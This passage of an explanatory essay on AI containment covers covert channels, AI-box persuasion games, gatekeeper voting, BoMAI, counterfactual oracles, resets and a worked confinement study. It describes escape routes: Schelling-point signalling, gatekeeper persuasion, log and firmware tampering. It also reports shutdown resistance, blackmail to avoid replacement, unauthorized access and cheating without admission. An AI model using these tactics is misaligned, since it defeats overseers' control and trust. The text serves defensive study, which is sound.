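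Capacity limits still work as Lampson intended, since the owner learns at most one bit. What no longer follows is that the harm is small. According to Schroeder de Witt, a designer can draw that conclusion only by also establishing at least one of three conditions:

- The sender isn't strategic, so it has no reason to choose the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver don't have enough in common to settle on a harmful fact without communicating.
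- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

The capacity condition is hard to meet for a single fact. A yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. If the fact is whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 1,000, its entropy is only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no". The channel would have to carry less than that to meet the condition.

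Keeping a channel's capacity slightly below the entropy of the harmful fact isn't enough to prevent harm either. If a channel gets a one-bit signal wrong 11 percent of the time, its capacity is only half a bit, but the receiver still gets the right answer 89 percent of the time. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. He concludes that, for a strategic sender, this amounts to removing the channel, which people can't do if they want to use the system.

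His objection is weak when a thief needs a lot of data, such as the weights of a large model, because a Schelling point can't compress them into one bit. When the secret is small, such as an encryption key, designers also need to limit what an attacker could do with it.

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more capable. Better monitoring helps overseers find and narrow channels, but better reasoning helps AI agents use whatever capacity remains. Evidence that they can coordinate this way is still limited. He cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same obvious choices in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that how well independent agents can agree on a compatible scheme depends on what they share, such as materials or a history of repeated interaction.

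### When the receiver is a person

A hidden code works only if the receiver is willing to read it. In Schroeder de Witt's example, the receiver wants the secret and tries to decode the signal. The people who question a confined AI are not its accomplices, so if it chooses an odd-numbered answer to signal that it has found a flaw in the containment layer, they won't notice, and nothing will happen.

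That reader could be another AI, such as a copy of the same model that runs elsewhere and sees the answer once the keepers publish it. Because the copy has the same training, it may well interpret an odd number as the first AI intended. This is a good reason to keep answers private. *The AGI Containment Problem* also considers publishing an AI's output much riskier than showing it to developers. Keepers should also avoid giving the answers to other AI systems for analysis.

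The objection applies to the ordinary meaning of an answer even without an accomplice. When the keepers ask a question, they supply the code themselves by deciding what "yes" will mean and what they will do about it. If they have already asked about a damaging fact, the AI doesn't need to find one that both sides will recognize.

These invented questions show how little the number of bits may have to do with the harm:

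| Question | Bits | What a false answer could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 harmless compounds should the laboratory test next? | 10 | A wasted test |
| Which of 16 approved sites should get the first test well? | 4 | A dry well |
| Can the company skip the remaining safety trials of this drug? | 1 | Many deaths |

A better argument for short answers is that they let people decide in advance how to respond to each one. If people write down a response for every answer on the list and keep to it, the harm from one question can't exceed the harm from the worst of those responses. This holds however intelligent the AI is and whatever its goals are. A small n helps because people can plan 16 responses, but not one for every possible page of text.

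A list of the AI's possible answers has to include silence. If the AI can refuse to answer or crash, its response to a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes and can carry log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. The operators need a plan for the third outcome, because an engineer who opens the machine to repair it may give the AI another way to escape.

The argument also assumes that people can correctly judge their responses to the answer. The drug company could make its question much safer by treating "yes" as a reason to look at the data again and running the trials anyway, but it would then benefit less from the AI. Anyone who acts on an answer that nobody can check has to trust the AI, however short the answer is.

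### Persuading the reader

People may also fail to keep to the responses they planned, particularly if the AI can talk to them. In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing this in a game called the AI-box experiment. He played a confined AI and talked by text for at least two hours with another person, who played a gatekeeper able to release it. Both of the first two gatekeepers let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky would pay the first $10 and the second $20 for refusing.

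The rules he wrote afterward require the gatekeeper to keep talking but let the gatekeeper refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count, because the release has to be voluntary. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more games for higher stakes, in the thousands of dollars, and won one, which brought his record to three wins in five games. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, that record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They weren't, because they had approached him. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* also lists 26 games by Justin Corwin, who often got out, but not always. Corwin chose his own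 subjects and set no time limit.

The secrecy is a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check which arguments worked or whether they would work on a trained gatekeeper with something real to lose. Still, the games show that some people who were sure they would refuse changed their minds. *The AGI Containment Problem*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence should do at least as well as the people who played the AI, but only "if it can have a conversation with a human". The games are therefore weak evidence about an AI that can only choose from a list.

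In another respect, the game understates the danger. A player who gets the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine hasn't won, but a real AI might not need to be released if it can persuade somebody to build the machine.

There is now much better evidence on how persuasive AI is in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. Leading AI models moved the ratings about 14 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

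The researchers also made the AI write about as much as a debater and wait about as long before replying. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. This supports the idea that limiting an AI's output makes it less persuasive, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as a very good human.

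That limit was also far looser than a list of 16 answers. Ordinary English carries roughly 10 bits per word, so six messages of 55 words carry about 3,300 bits, while one choice from the list carries four. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's persuasiveness depended largely on how many factual claims it made, whether or not they were accurate. An AI that only picks a number can't make claims of its own.

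Keepers who allow longer answers shouldn't rely on their sense of whether the AI is honest. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. A delay before acting might help, because the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who rated the same positions again 5 to 10 months later. The experiment doesn't show how much of that decline happens in a day or a week, and it measured political opinions rather than decisions to release an AI.

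### Requiring several people to agree

Yudkowsky's rules allow only one gatekeeper, though he listed committees as a variant that others might try. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, propose a similar defense in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They hypothesize that an AI can't be sure of persuading people and risks detection if it tries. Controls that require several people to approve an action, or to combine their parts of a secret, make persuasion harder still.

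The benefit depends on how persuasive the AI is. The table assumes that the AI has the same chance of persuading each person and that their decisions are independent. It compares a rule that requires approval from all five members of a group with one that requires approval from any five of seven. Guillotine uses the second rule for loosening an AI's isolation.

| Chance of persuading one person | All five of five | At least five of seven |
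|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 8% | 42% |
| 90% | 59% | 97% |

Either rule works very well against an AI that persuades one person in ten. But if the AI persuades nine in ten, the five-of-seven rule is worse than a single gatekeeper, because the AI can fail with two people and still win. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, rates the report's discussion of persuasion above the rest but questions its claim that several people in series can reliably make an AI's chance of success "vanishingly small". The table suggests that this claim holds for a moderately persuasive AI but not for an extremely persuasive one.

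The decisions may also not be independent. If all five people react to the same message in the same way, five gatekeepers are no better than one. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive...* sets out two assumptions for a defense of this kind. The first is that a person persuaded by the AI can't persuade a colleague by the same method. The paper mentions a possible exception, which is information that people feel compelled to share with everyone. The second assumption is that persuasion takes time, so no ten words are enough. Keepers could make the assumptions more realistic by having each gatekeeper decide alone before talking to the others.

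The risk also grows with repeated attempts. An AI with a 0.02 percent chance of success on each attempt would have a nearly one in five chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. This is why Vermeer and Heitzenrater's point about detection matters. If any gatekeeper can report a suspicious argument and end the run, the AI has to persuade enough people without alarming anyone, and it may get only one attempt.

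An AI that can only choose answers from a list may still be able to persuade people by being right. After it makes 200 correct choices from a list of 16, its keepers may decide that it deserves a longer list or a chance to explain itself. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive...* describes this kind of persuasion, in which an AI earns trust to use later against the safeguards. The keepers can require several people, including some who haven't seen the AI's record, to approve any change to the list. An AI that cares only about its current answer would have no reason to build up such a record.

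## Giving the system no reason to reach outside

Designers can go further and arrange an AI's rewards so that nothing it could do outside the boundary would earn it more.

Limits on an AI are safer if it has no reason to escape them. As Omohundro warned, a system with a reason to break out will search for the gaps that a proof leaves. An AI with nothing to gain might still find one by accident, but engineers are much better at dealing with accidents than with attacks.

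A preference for staying inside doesn't replace an external proof, though. People can prove that a supervisor enforces a deadline, but nobody can yet prove what a large trained network will aim for in every situation. A preference also covers only the AI that has it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when an agent builds a second agent, it does so to raise its own score, so it is unlikely to copy its safety mechanisms into the new one. Holtman considers how to stop all such sub-agents an unsolved problem. A limit enforced from outside applies to every program on the machine, including any the AI starts.

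### A reward that stops at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) addresses a problem with reinforcement learning. A sufficiently capable learner could get more reward by taking control of whatever provides the reward than by doing its task. If it also neutralized everybody who might interfere, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. The paper proposes a design, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), in which the learner gains nothing from such a plan.

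BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of these exchanges and a time limit. The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves. BoMAI then gets a reward of 0 for every remaining exchange.

Suppose an episode has 20 exchanges and the operator has given a reward of 0.8 for each of the first 12. If BoMAI then persuades the operator to leave, its total stays at 9.6, when it could have risen to as much as 17.6 had the operator stayed.

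The argument that BoMAI has no use for the outside world is short:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to raise its reward for the current episode.
2. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then, the episode is over and the operator has given all its rewards.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't raise the reward that BoMAI is trying to raise.

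This depends on the room. In the longer journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. Its operating system is formally verified. Cohen and colleagues think the room is "well within the budget of a nation or a large company".

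The operator is there to give rewards, not to guard the system. A program could give rewards for simple tasks, but only a person can judge a research plan or an argument.

### What BoMAI has to believe

BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, and those beliefs may be wrong. It considers a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's next reply and reward. After each exchange, it raises the probability of the models that predicted well and lowers the probability of the others. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it.

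Two models can fit everything that has happened so far and still give BoMAI different motives. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI plans with the second model, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the memory cell.

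Cohen and colleagues therefore make models of the second kind less probable from the start. Each model has limited memory for its calculations during an episode and unlimited memory for its calculations between episodes. The starting probability of a model contains the factor

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens and catch up on outside events afterward. It then needs memory only for the room. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take more memory. If it needs 20 extra cells, a β of 1/2 makes it about a million times less probable at the start, and a β of 1/10 makes it 10²⁰ times less probable.

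A model is "benign" if the reward in it doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions could have changed. The main safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onward, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1.

Designers can get a probability of 99.9 percent by making β small enough, though the theorem doesn't specify how small. An agent that plans with a benign model predicts no benefit from changing the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious.

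The proof combines two mathematical results with an assumption. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes almost perfectly accurate. If β is small enough, the chosen model also probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model would. Cohen and colleagues assume that any model this accurate that isn't benign needs more memory than the perfectly accurate one. The chosen model is therefore probably benign.

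The theorem also assumes that BoMAI's collection includes a true model of the world, which is possible only if a computer program supplied with random numbers could in principle simulate the world. The room must also not leak, and nobody can have tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the easiest to doubt. To test whether larger environments need more memory, Cohen and colleagues compared successful neural networks for ten simulated control tasks. For the three tasks with two to four variables, the networks' widest layers had between 8 and 24 neurons. For the two tasks with 24 variables, they had 400 and 1,600. Larger environments tended to need more memory, but the fourfold difference between the two 24-variable tasks shows that other factors matter too. The theorem depends on a narrower claim, that modelling a room together with its surroundings takes more memory than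 modelling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues found no data on that and don't claim to have settled the question.

### Before the limit

BoMAI's guarantee applies only from some unknown episode onward, which could be the hundredth or the billionth, and the keepers would get no signal when it began to apply. Making β smaller raises the probability that BoMAI ends up unambitious, but it probably also delays the guarantee, because it lowers the starting probability of accurate models that need a lot of memory.

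Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and offer it as a theoretical starting point for practical designs.

BoMAI would provably become useful. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor. The probability of calling on the mentor falls toward zero, and BoMAI's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The mentor therefore matters most early on, when the safety theorem offers no protection.

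For that period, Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans involving that world. They accept that some readers will regard this as "hand-waving".

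The argument is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge, but a language model would enter the room after reading a large part of the internet. It would know a great deal about banks, computer networks and people before its first episode, but would still have to learn how opening the door affects its reward. The systems that people are most likely to confine would therefore learn about the outside world first, which is the more dangerous order.

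Even an AI with no reason to change the outside world may harm it, because it also has no reason to avoid harm. BoMAI's reward depends on convincing the operator, so it will give a convincing wrong answer if that scores better than the truth. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous. The operators can learn from a faulty answer and, in a later episode, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This approach is reasonable for a mathematical proof but too relaxed for a drug or a bridge, where people may discover the fault only after somebody has died.

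The BoMAI paper takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to withdraw the threat afterward. The paper answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. That works only if the operator recognizes which of their own later actions would carry out the threat.

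### An oracle rewarded only for unread answers

BoMAI's reward comes from a person who has read its answer, so it has a reason to influence that person. Armstrong and O'Rourke remove this reason with their counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Unlike their low-bandwidth oracle, it can give answers of any length. It works like this:

1. The keepers ask for a forecast of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
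2. The oracle writes its forecast, o.
3. Usually, the keepers switch the oracle off with a reward of 0 and only then read the forecast.
4. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the forecast from everybody. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

A message that would persuade people to release the AI is now useless to it. If people read the message, the AI's reward is 0 whatever they do next, and if an erasure happens, the message persuades nobody.

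The oracle still has a reason to be accurate. Let E be an erasure and let I_E equal 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)², which penalizes the squared error.

To see why this produces an honest forecast, let p be the probability of an erasure and m the expected value of F if one happens. The expected reward is then

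−p × [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²],

where Var(F | E) measures how much F varies around m. Nobody reads the forecast in an erasure, so the oracle can't change either m or the variance by what it writes. The only part it controls is (m − o)², which is smallest when o = m. The value of p doesn't affect the best answer, so erasures can be rare.

For example, suppose that if no forecast is published, the share price has a 75 percent chance of being 100 and a 25 percent chance of being 60. A forecast of 90, the expected price, has an average squared error of 300, while a forecast of either 80 or 100 has one of 400.

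Many other scoring rules work too. For any strictly convex, differentiable function g (one whose graph always curves upward), Armstrong and O'Rourke use

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o).

This is the height at F of the line tangent to the curve at o. The expected score is the line's height at m. Because the curve bends upward, the line lies below it everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

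The oracle must not be able to influence whether an erasure happens. With the squared-error rule, its reward is negative in an erasure and zero otherwise, so it would prevent erasures if it could. Adding a large bonus to the score would give it a reason to cause them instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring system. The scoring system and the random device that decides on erasures should therefore be part of the trusted base, outside the oracle's reach.

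The keepers can ask only questions that the automatic system can score. If they want to know whether a medical treatment works, they must test it when an erasure occurs, even though they never see the forecast. They can ask many questions at once and add up the scores.

### Accurate forecasts of a world that doesn't happen

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, their reactions changed the profit to

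0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast).

A small neural network with 128 hidden neurons made the forecasts and learned only from the erasures. Its error in those cases fell to zero.

When people read the forecasts, however, the error stayed above zero. For a company that would have made a profit of 6 by itself, the trained oracle forecasts 6, investors and customers react, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. More training can't remove this error, because the oracle has learned what would happen if nobody read its forecast. If every company came up equally often, a perfectly trained oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on the forecasts that people read.

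An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would instead forecast 10.5 for this company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would come true only because the oracle had made it.

For warnings, people usually want the counterfactual forecast. If an oracle forecasts that an epidemic would kill 10,000 people without its warning, people can act on the forecast so that fewer die. As Holtman points out, a prediction of a future risk should ideally lead people to prevent it.

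Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure would undermine the first oracle, though the keepers may be tempted to do it because they still need an answer. Suppose they ask about the company that would make a profit of 6, and the second oracle forecasts 6. People read this forecast and the profit becomes 7.8. If the first oracle expects this, it earns its best score by forecasting 7.8, so its reward again depends on how people react to an AI's answer.

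The keepers want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if both oracles' answers are erased. The first oracle instead forecasts E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of whatever the second oracle tells people. The keepers therefore have to leave the question unanswered after an erasure, and the oracle has to believe they will.

Holtman proposes a version that needs no real erasures. The oracle learns a model of the real world and makes a copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would be the best forecast in the copy, then displays that answer in the real world. The keepers can read every answer, but the oracle has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, which they never see in reality. Holtman suggests that it could learn this from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions. The method still depends on an accurate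 model of the world, and people who routinely consulted a second oracle would spoil it in the same way.

Holtman is cautious about such designs. Removing one unwanted incentive tends to draw attention to less likely failures and to incentives that arise indirectly, so he recommends many separate measures that each reduce the remaining risk.

### Bounded tasks, metered knowledge and resets

Designers can also limit what an AI knows, what it remembers and how far its task extends. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagines that developers already have an AI that can build better AIs but whose contents nobody understands. They use it to produce the smallest program that still has a general ability to learn. Shrinking the program tends to remove facts, since they take up space and can be learned later, and should also remove any detailed plans for the outside world.

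The developers then make copies of this nearly empty learner and teach each copy one specialty, using material they have checked. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft would learn about structures, heat and airflow but nothing about language or politics. It couldn't work out the missing facts by intelligence alone, because facts such as the vocabulary of Chinese can't be derived from physics.

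Each specialist AI receives a problem and a fixed amount of computing power, delivers an answer and stops. The developers then restore a saved copy from before the task. Because it restarts from the same copy each time, the AI sees only one problem, whereas a thousand engineering problems might reveal a lot about the people who set them. Useful results can go into a catalog of designs, so the system as a whole improves even though each AI retains nothing from earlier tasks.

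Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that bounded tasks should also weaken the motive to seek power. Omohundro's chess robot seeks power because it has future games to win. A system whose only goal is to translate one sentence has no use for a larger computer next year. Trying to get one would waste resources, so developers who train the system to be fast and efficient would tend to train such behavior out.

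This argument works against long planning that uses a lot of computation, but not against habits that use very little. Drexler claims that a system's hidden activities won't be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its task. A tendency to choose the wording that helps another copy of the AI might use almost no resources, so pressure to save resources wouldn't remove it.

Resets also make it harder for several AIs to work together against the people confining them. For example, two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. Drexler recommends using many different systems, rewarding some for finding faults in the others' answers, and starting each task without memory of earlier ones. A single critic could then expose the others, and none could build a history of cooperation. This argument is much more convincing for systems with different training than for copies of one model,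 which may share the same Schelling points and so choose the same plan without communicating.

Today's leading language models learn from enormous collections of text, which is almost the opposite of metered knowledge. By 2019, Drexler accepted that some tasks require broad knowledge. A good translator needs to know about sports, history and chemistry, but its task is still only to translate. With such a system, the narrow task and the reset have to provide most of the protection. Drexler had warned in 2015 that his techniques couldn't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a dangerous system.

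### Tools and agents

Drexler's proposal is part of a longer dispute about whether people need to build AIs that pursue goals in the world. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a powerful AI could be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A much more capable tool could work out a plan and show it to people without having any goal that depended on whether they followed it.

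In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that agents would outcompete tools. An agent can trade shares or repair a server immediately, whereas a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because thinking well involves choosing what to calculate, which data to examine and which experiment to try next.

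Drexler thinks people can get the benefits of general AI without building a general agent. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he describes AI systems as services that do what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Together, many such services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services. Some could be agents with limited jobs. In a later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he accepts that dangerous superintelligent agents could still emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

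Gwern has been right about what companies would build, since coding agents now routinely write and run their own programs. The commercial argument matters less for confinement, because keepers who put up with deadlines and sealed rooms have already accepted that their AI will be slower than its competitors. But removing an AI's ability to act doesn't determine its goals. A model that can only write text might still choose its words to bring about something nobody asked for.

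Experiments on current models give some evidence about this. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of math problems and told it that a script would shut down its computer partway through. In some runs, o3 disabled the script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The same year, Anthropic tested models from several developers as email assistants in a fictional company. Some of them blackmailed an executive who was planning to replace them, though the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement.

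The shutdown experiment and the 2026 breakout, in which two OpenAI models apparently went looking for help with a test, both look more like excessive persistence at a task than long-term ambition. The blackmail experiment is better evidence of an aim beyond the task, but its artificial setting makes it hard to know how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

A reward that ended with the episode might have removed the motive for blackmail, since being replaced later wouldn't reduce that reward. The motive for the 2026 breakout would have remained, because information that helps with a test raises the score in the same episode. BoMAI avoids this problem only because its room keeps the outside world out of reach until the episode ends. Keepers without such a room need to ensure that nothing the AI could reach during a run would improve its score. For example, they can keep the correct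 answers and the scoring program on a separate machine, and calculate the score only after switching the AI off.

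## Studying and using a confined system

To study a confined AI, researchers need a secure box and results that the AI can't falsify. Anyone who uses its answers also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### What a research container needs

*The AGI Containment Problem*, by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, describes a hypothetical, very capable AI that plays Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Some Mario games have bugs that let a player run arbitrary code, and the AI could use such a bug to set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits into the score's four bytes. If the software that reads the score can store larger numbers, the AI also has a reason to look for bugs in that software, and it might end up running its own code on the researchers' server. Researchers would want to test for such behavior before relying on the AI, but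 the tests may themselves be unsafe.

The paper lists what a container for research should provide:

- The AI has no inputs or outputs that the researchers didn't intend. For example, it can't read deleted files that remain on a disk, or send radio signals by varying its computation.
- Researchers can repeat any run exactly. All randomness comes from a seed they supply, so they can add new instruments, run the AI again on the same inputs and get the same result.
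- The AI can't alter the instruments. Logs and debuggers show what it really computed, and it can't remove the tripwires, which are automatic checks that shut it down if something looks wrong.
- Experiments that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, can't exchange information.
- After each test, researchers can restore the hardware to its original state, including the firmware, which is the software built into devices such as disks.

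Exact repetition also helps researchers find hidden inputs. If two runs with the same inputs and seed give different results, something else influenced at least one of them. The cause may be a harmless rounding difference or a previously unknown channel.

Disconnecting a computer from the network removes only one route in and out. The AI can still falsify its own log, change a disk's firmware so that its changes survive a reset, or leave data for the next experiment on the same machine. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, conclude that disconnection does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. They regard containment as a tool for testing AIs during development, not as a long-term solution. They also doubt that developers in a competitive field would accept measures as costly as homomorphic encryption. Responsible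 developers, they suggest, might accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude as without containment.

People can also be wrong about whether a computer is disconnected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million and found no others as serious. Such searches depend on accurate transcripts, so the AI must not be able to edit them.

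Asking the AI what it did is a poor substitute for independent records. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests of five leading models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when the testers asked.

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people during an AISI test. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns, use credentials they can revoke quickly, and not rely only on prompts or a model's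 built-in safeguards. These precautions are sensible, but they don't prove that a system is confined.

### One study from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to know how much computing power a confined AI needs to design a sorting network, which is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of numbers in order. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps the numbers there if they are in the wrong order. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any three numbers. In this example, the AI has to design a network that sorts any 13 numbers with exactly 45 comparisons.

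The researchers write down the question and the test for a correct answer before the run, so that they can't change the standard after seeing the result and the AI can't influence what they ask. They chose this question because a simple program can check the answer. By a standard theorem, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 lists of zeros and ones of length 13, so the program needs only 8,192 × 45 = 368,640 comparisons.

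Next, they set the deadline and the compute cap. They give the AI one chip that can't exceed 10¹⁴ operations per second in any number format, and a separate device cuts the power after 1,000 seconds, so the AI can't perform more than 10¹⁷ operations. The deadline limits how long it can look for flaws in the container, and the cap keeps it from using extra hardware to do more work in that time.

The AI answers with a list of 45 pairs of positions, each chosen from 78 possible pairs, so the list can carry up to 45 × log₂ 78, or about 283 bits. The researchers only need to know whether the AI succeeded, so the supervisor keeps the list in a sealed file and releases only a "pass" or "fail". Silence counts as a fail. This limits each run to one bit, which is too little to carry a persuasive message or stolen data.

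For the run, the supervisor loads a saved copy of the AI and supplies the seed. No other experiment uses the machine, so the AI can't coordinate with another copy. No operator talks to the AI, and separate instruments record everything that crosses the boundary.

The checker runs on another computer after the AI's power is off. It accepts only 45 pairs of numbers between 1 and 13, which makes it hard for the AI to attack the checker with a malformed answer. It then tests the network on all 8,192 lists, so a false answer can't pass. The supervisor announces the result at a fixed time, because the AI could otherwise send information by finishing early or late.

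For each run, the researchers save the question, the seed, the exact version of the AI, the instrument readings and the result to storage that nobody can overwrite. This keeps the AI from altering the record and researchers from erasing failed runs. If something looks odd, the researchers can repeat the run with more instruments.

Finally, they erase the machine, restore its firmware and reload the saved copy, so the AI can't carry a plan into the next run or build up knowledge about the people studying it.

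Researchers could run the AI 20 times, with different seeds, at each of three caps on operations. If it succeeded in none of the runs at 10¹⁵ operations, 3 at 10¹⁶ and 17 at 10¹⁷, they would have a useful measurement from only 60 released bits, one per run. A pass proves that the AI can do the task within the cap, but a fail is weaker evidence because the AI might have failed on purpose.

### Answers that carry their own proof

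Answers that come with a proof are the safest kind to use, because a small program can check the proof and users don't have to trust whoever produced the answer. A sorting network is a simple example.

In November 2026, an AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes. These are shapes with flat sides, called facets, in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has six facets and a diameter of three.

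Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the diameter of a polytope with n facets in d dimensions is at most n − d. For the cube, that limit is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the limit by only about 5 percent. Mathematicians then asked whether a looser limit holds. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as stated in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), is that a single polynomial in n and d gives an upper limit on the diameter of every polytope.

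OpenAI published an internal model's 57-page disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, along with a version that Lean had checked. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports believing the result because of the Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used, what people asked it to do or how much they steered it. Lean's check does not depend on any of this information, so it would have accepted the same proof from a hostile AI in a sealed room.

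Mathematicians are getting used to trusting AI proofs on this basis. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of the company's results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". In December, OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is false, but only one had a Lean version. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that the other might be nonsense, even though it used methods Morrison had helped develop.

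But Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement expresses what they meant. Suppose someone mistakenly defined a polytope's diameter as the length of the longest path that never visits a corner twice. A 10-dimensional cube has 20 facets and a true diameter of 10, but the longest such path visits all 1,024 corners and has 1,023 edges. In d dimensions, the path has 2^d − 1 edges, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in d. An AI could then "disprove" the conjecture with ordinary cubes, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

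People can catch many such mistakes by trying the definitions on cases they understand. For example, the faulty definition gives the ordinary cube a diameter of 7 instead of 3. People can also choose definitions that stay close to normal mathematical usage, as Tan (2026) did when formalising another result in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*. During this work, Tan also found many errors in the original informal proof.

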